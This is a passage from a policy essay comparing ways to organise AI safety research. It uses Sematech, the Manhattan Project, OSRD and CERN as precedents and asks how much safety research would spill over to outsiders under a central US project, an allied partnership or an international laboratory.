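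### Shared research at Sematech

Fourteen leading US chip companies formed the research consortium Sematech in 1987, when they were losing sales to Japanese firms. The government gave the consortium $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether Sematech committed its members to do more of the research that benefits other firms, or let them spend less by sharing research they would otherwise have duplicated.

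The evidence favors sharing, but it is moderate at best. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review, reports that Irwin and Klenow studied data on semiconductor firms from 1971 to 1993 and found a small, only marginally significant fall in members' research spending relative to their sales. Companies chose whether to join, so those that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't capture.

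If sharing did cause the fall, it would count as crowding out even though the companies may have lost nothing useful. Suppose five AI companies each spend $20 million a year developing similar tests for deception, then set up a shared laboratory that does the same work for $40 million, with the government paying half. Private spending falls from $100 million to $20 million, but every company still has the tests. Whether safety research benefits depends mainly on what the companies do with the $80 million they saved.

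Duplication still has some value in a field with no reliable methods. Five teams may find different failures, or one may notice that another's test doesn't work. A shared laboratory suits tasks where most developers need the same thing, such as a standard format for reporting incidents. OSRD's approach of paying for several competing methods makes more sense for deciding which theory of deception is right, even though it costs more.

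A consortium can also share a lot among its members and little with anyone else. Sematech's founders wanted to help American firms compete with foreign ones. An AI consortium open only to the largest American companies would exclude universities, smaller developers and foreign laboratories. To produce safety spillovers, it would need a rule for releasing its results to non-members.

### Applying the lessons to proposed AI projects

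In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". More detailed proposals differ a lot in who would take part and what outsiders would receive.

#### A central project with safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make a single US government project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Each approach to alignment would have its own team, because nobody knows which will work.

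She also wants bad news to reach the top quickly. Teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a list drawn up in advance. For emergencies, she suggests copying a US intelligence system called CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought the project was ignoring a risk could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

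These features could make an accident less likely, but they mostly send information to higher levels of the project rather than to people outside it. None of her seven main features is a rule for publishing safety results, although one team would work with other countries on ways to verify AI agreements.

Hastings-Woodhouse also points out that the government might use the Defense Production Act to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this is disputed. If it does, outside safety researchers could lose access to new American models even if the project published all its papers.

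#### A US-led allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments. It would start with a pilot project, grow if that went well, and only later absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would give members a reason to join and follow the rules. Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single state or by large technology companies. He expects this to take years or decades, which may be too slow for a race that has already begun.

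The Second World War offers some evidence that allies can share secret research. In 1940, a British mission gave American scientists the cavity magnetron, a device that made much better radar possible, along with other secret designs. The two countries then exchanged researchers for the rest of the war. A partnership of allied governments could share AI safety results in the same way, without publishing them. But non-members, including China, would not receive the results, and each new member would add a government that might object to releasing them.

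#### An international laboratory

People who call for a "CERN for AI" have two different institutions in mind. CERN is the European physics laboratory that 12 countries founded in 1954. Its founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. In 1993, it released the World Wide Web software for anyone to use.

One kind of proposal would bring all the most advanced AI development into a single international facility and ban it elsewhere. Such a facility would need strict security, so it would resemble the Manhattan Project more than CERN. The other kind would create an institution that does only safety research and leaves model building to companies or states. This institution could adopt most of CERN's publication rule, perhaps with a short review to remove instructions for misuse. But it would have no frontier models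 of its own, so developers would have to supply them, and states in a race might refuse.

#### Five questions for any project

The table gives the most likely arrangements if nobody writes special rules for safety research. Most are inferences from each project's structure and the precedents above.

| | Central US project | US-led allied partnership | International safety laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
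| **Who sets topics?** | Project leaders | Member governments and companies | Scientists, within aims the member states agree |
| **Who may publish?** | Staff with official permission | Staff, if the members agree | Staff, after a short safety review |
| **Who owns results?** | The US government, with some rights for contractors | Members, under negotiated terms | The laboratory, with free use by anyone |
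| **Who gets model access?** | Cleared staff | Vetted staff from member countries | Staff and visitors, if developers supply models |
| **When does secrecy end?** | When officials decide | When members agree | After the review, for most results |

The safety laboratory looks best for spillovers on every row except access to models. A central project looks worst, but better contract terms could improve it on several rows. The project could pay universities to work on broad safety problems outside the secure site. It could decide before each award whether the work needed to be secret, as Reagan's Directive 189 already requires for federally funded university research. It could also let those universities study an older model, which would cost little and reveal less about the newest one.

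Ending secrecy may be the hardest part to get right, because an AI race may never end in a mass release like the one after the Second World War. A project could instead release each safety result after two years unless its board voted to keep it secret. Officials would then have to justify secrecy rather than openness. The board might still vote for secrecy every time, but there would be a record of how often it did.

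### Is the Manhattan Project the wrong comparison?

Some experts think comparisons with the Manhattan Project mislead policymakers. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that AI companies release their products to the public, and that much of the harm could come later, from people who misuse them. Nuclear weapons are not released this way, so a policy based on keeping one secret device from an enemy could miss much of the danger from AI.

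*Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) raises a similar objection. The Manhattan Project had one technical goal and one customer, and it needed little cooperation from other countries and hardly any change in how its users worked. AI safety research has many goals, and every developer is a potential user. The paper argues that OSRD as a whole is a better model for some modern problems, because it worked on dozens of problems at once and helped people put the results into practice.

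OSRD is an imperfect model for AI. It could do a lot of good just by funding fields that had almost no public money, whereas private companies already employ many of the leading AI researchers and own the best models. OSRD's main customer was also the American military, which could order its units to use a new device, while no government can order every AI developer in the world to adopt a safety method.

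Supporters of a single project can reply that it could do more safety work than competing companies can. With no domestic rival about to overtake it, it could spend longer on testing, fund several approaches to alignment and pause if they failed. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race gives this argument some support, because having fewer competitors lowers the risk in the model. But the project might not choose to do that extra work. If officials had created it to beat China, it would still be in a race, and they might judge its leaders mainly by how fast it advanced.

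More safety research inside a state-led project also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can use more of it. Suppose competing companies do 100 units of research, devote 3% of it to safety and let outsiders use half the safety results, or 1.5 units. A single project of the same size that devoted 10% to safety would produce 10 units, but it would have to release at least 15% of them to give outsiders as much. That might be easy if the results were general methods, but it might be impossible if they were findings about a classified model.

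A US project would not control Chinese developers, and other groups would probably reach the same capabilities later with cheaper chips and better algorithms. By then, the project might have known for years how to prevent an accident that they were about to cause. Outsiders would need less safety research if the project were the only developer of dangerous systems, because its own staff could then apply each result to every such system.
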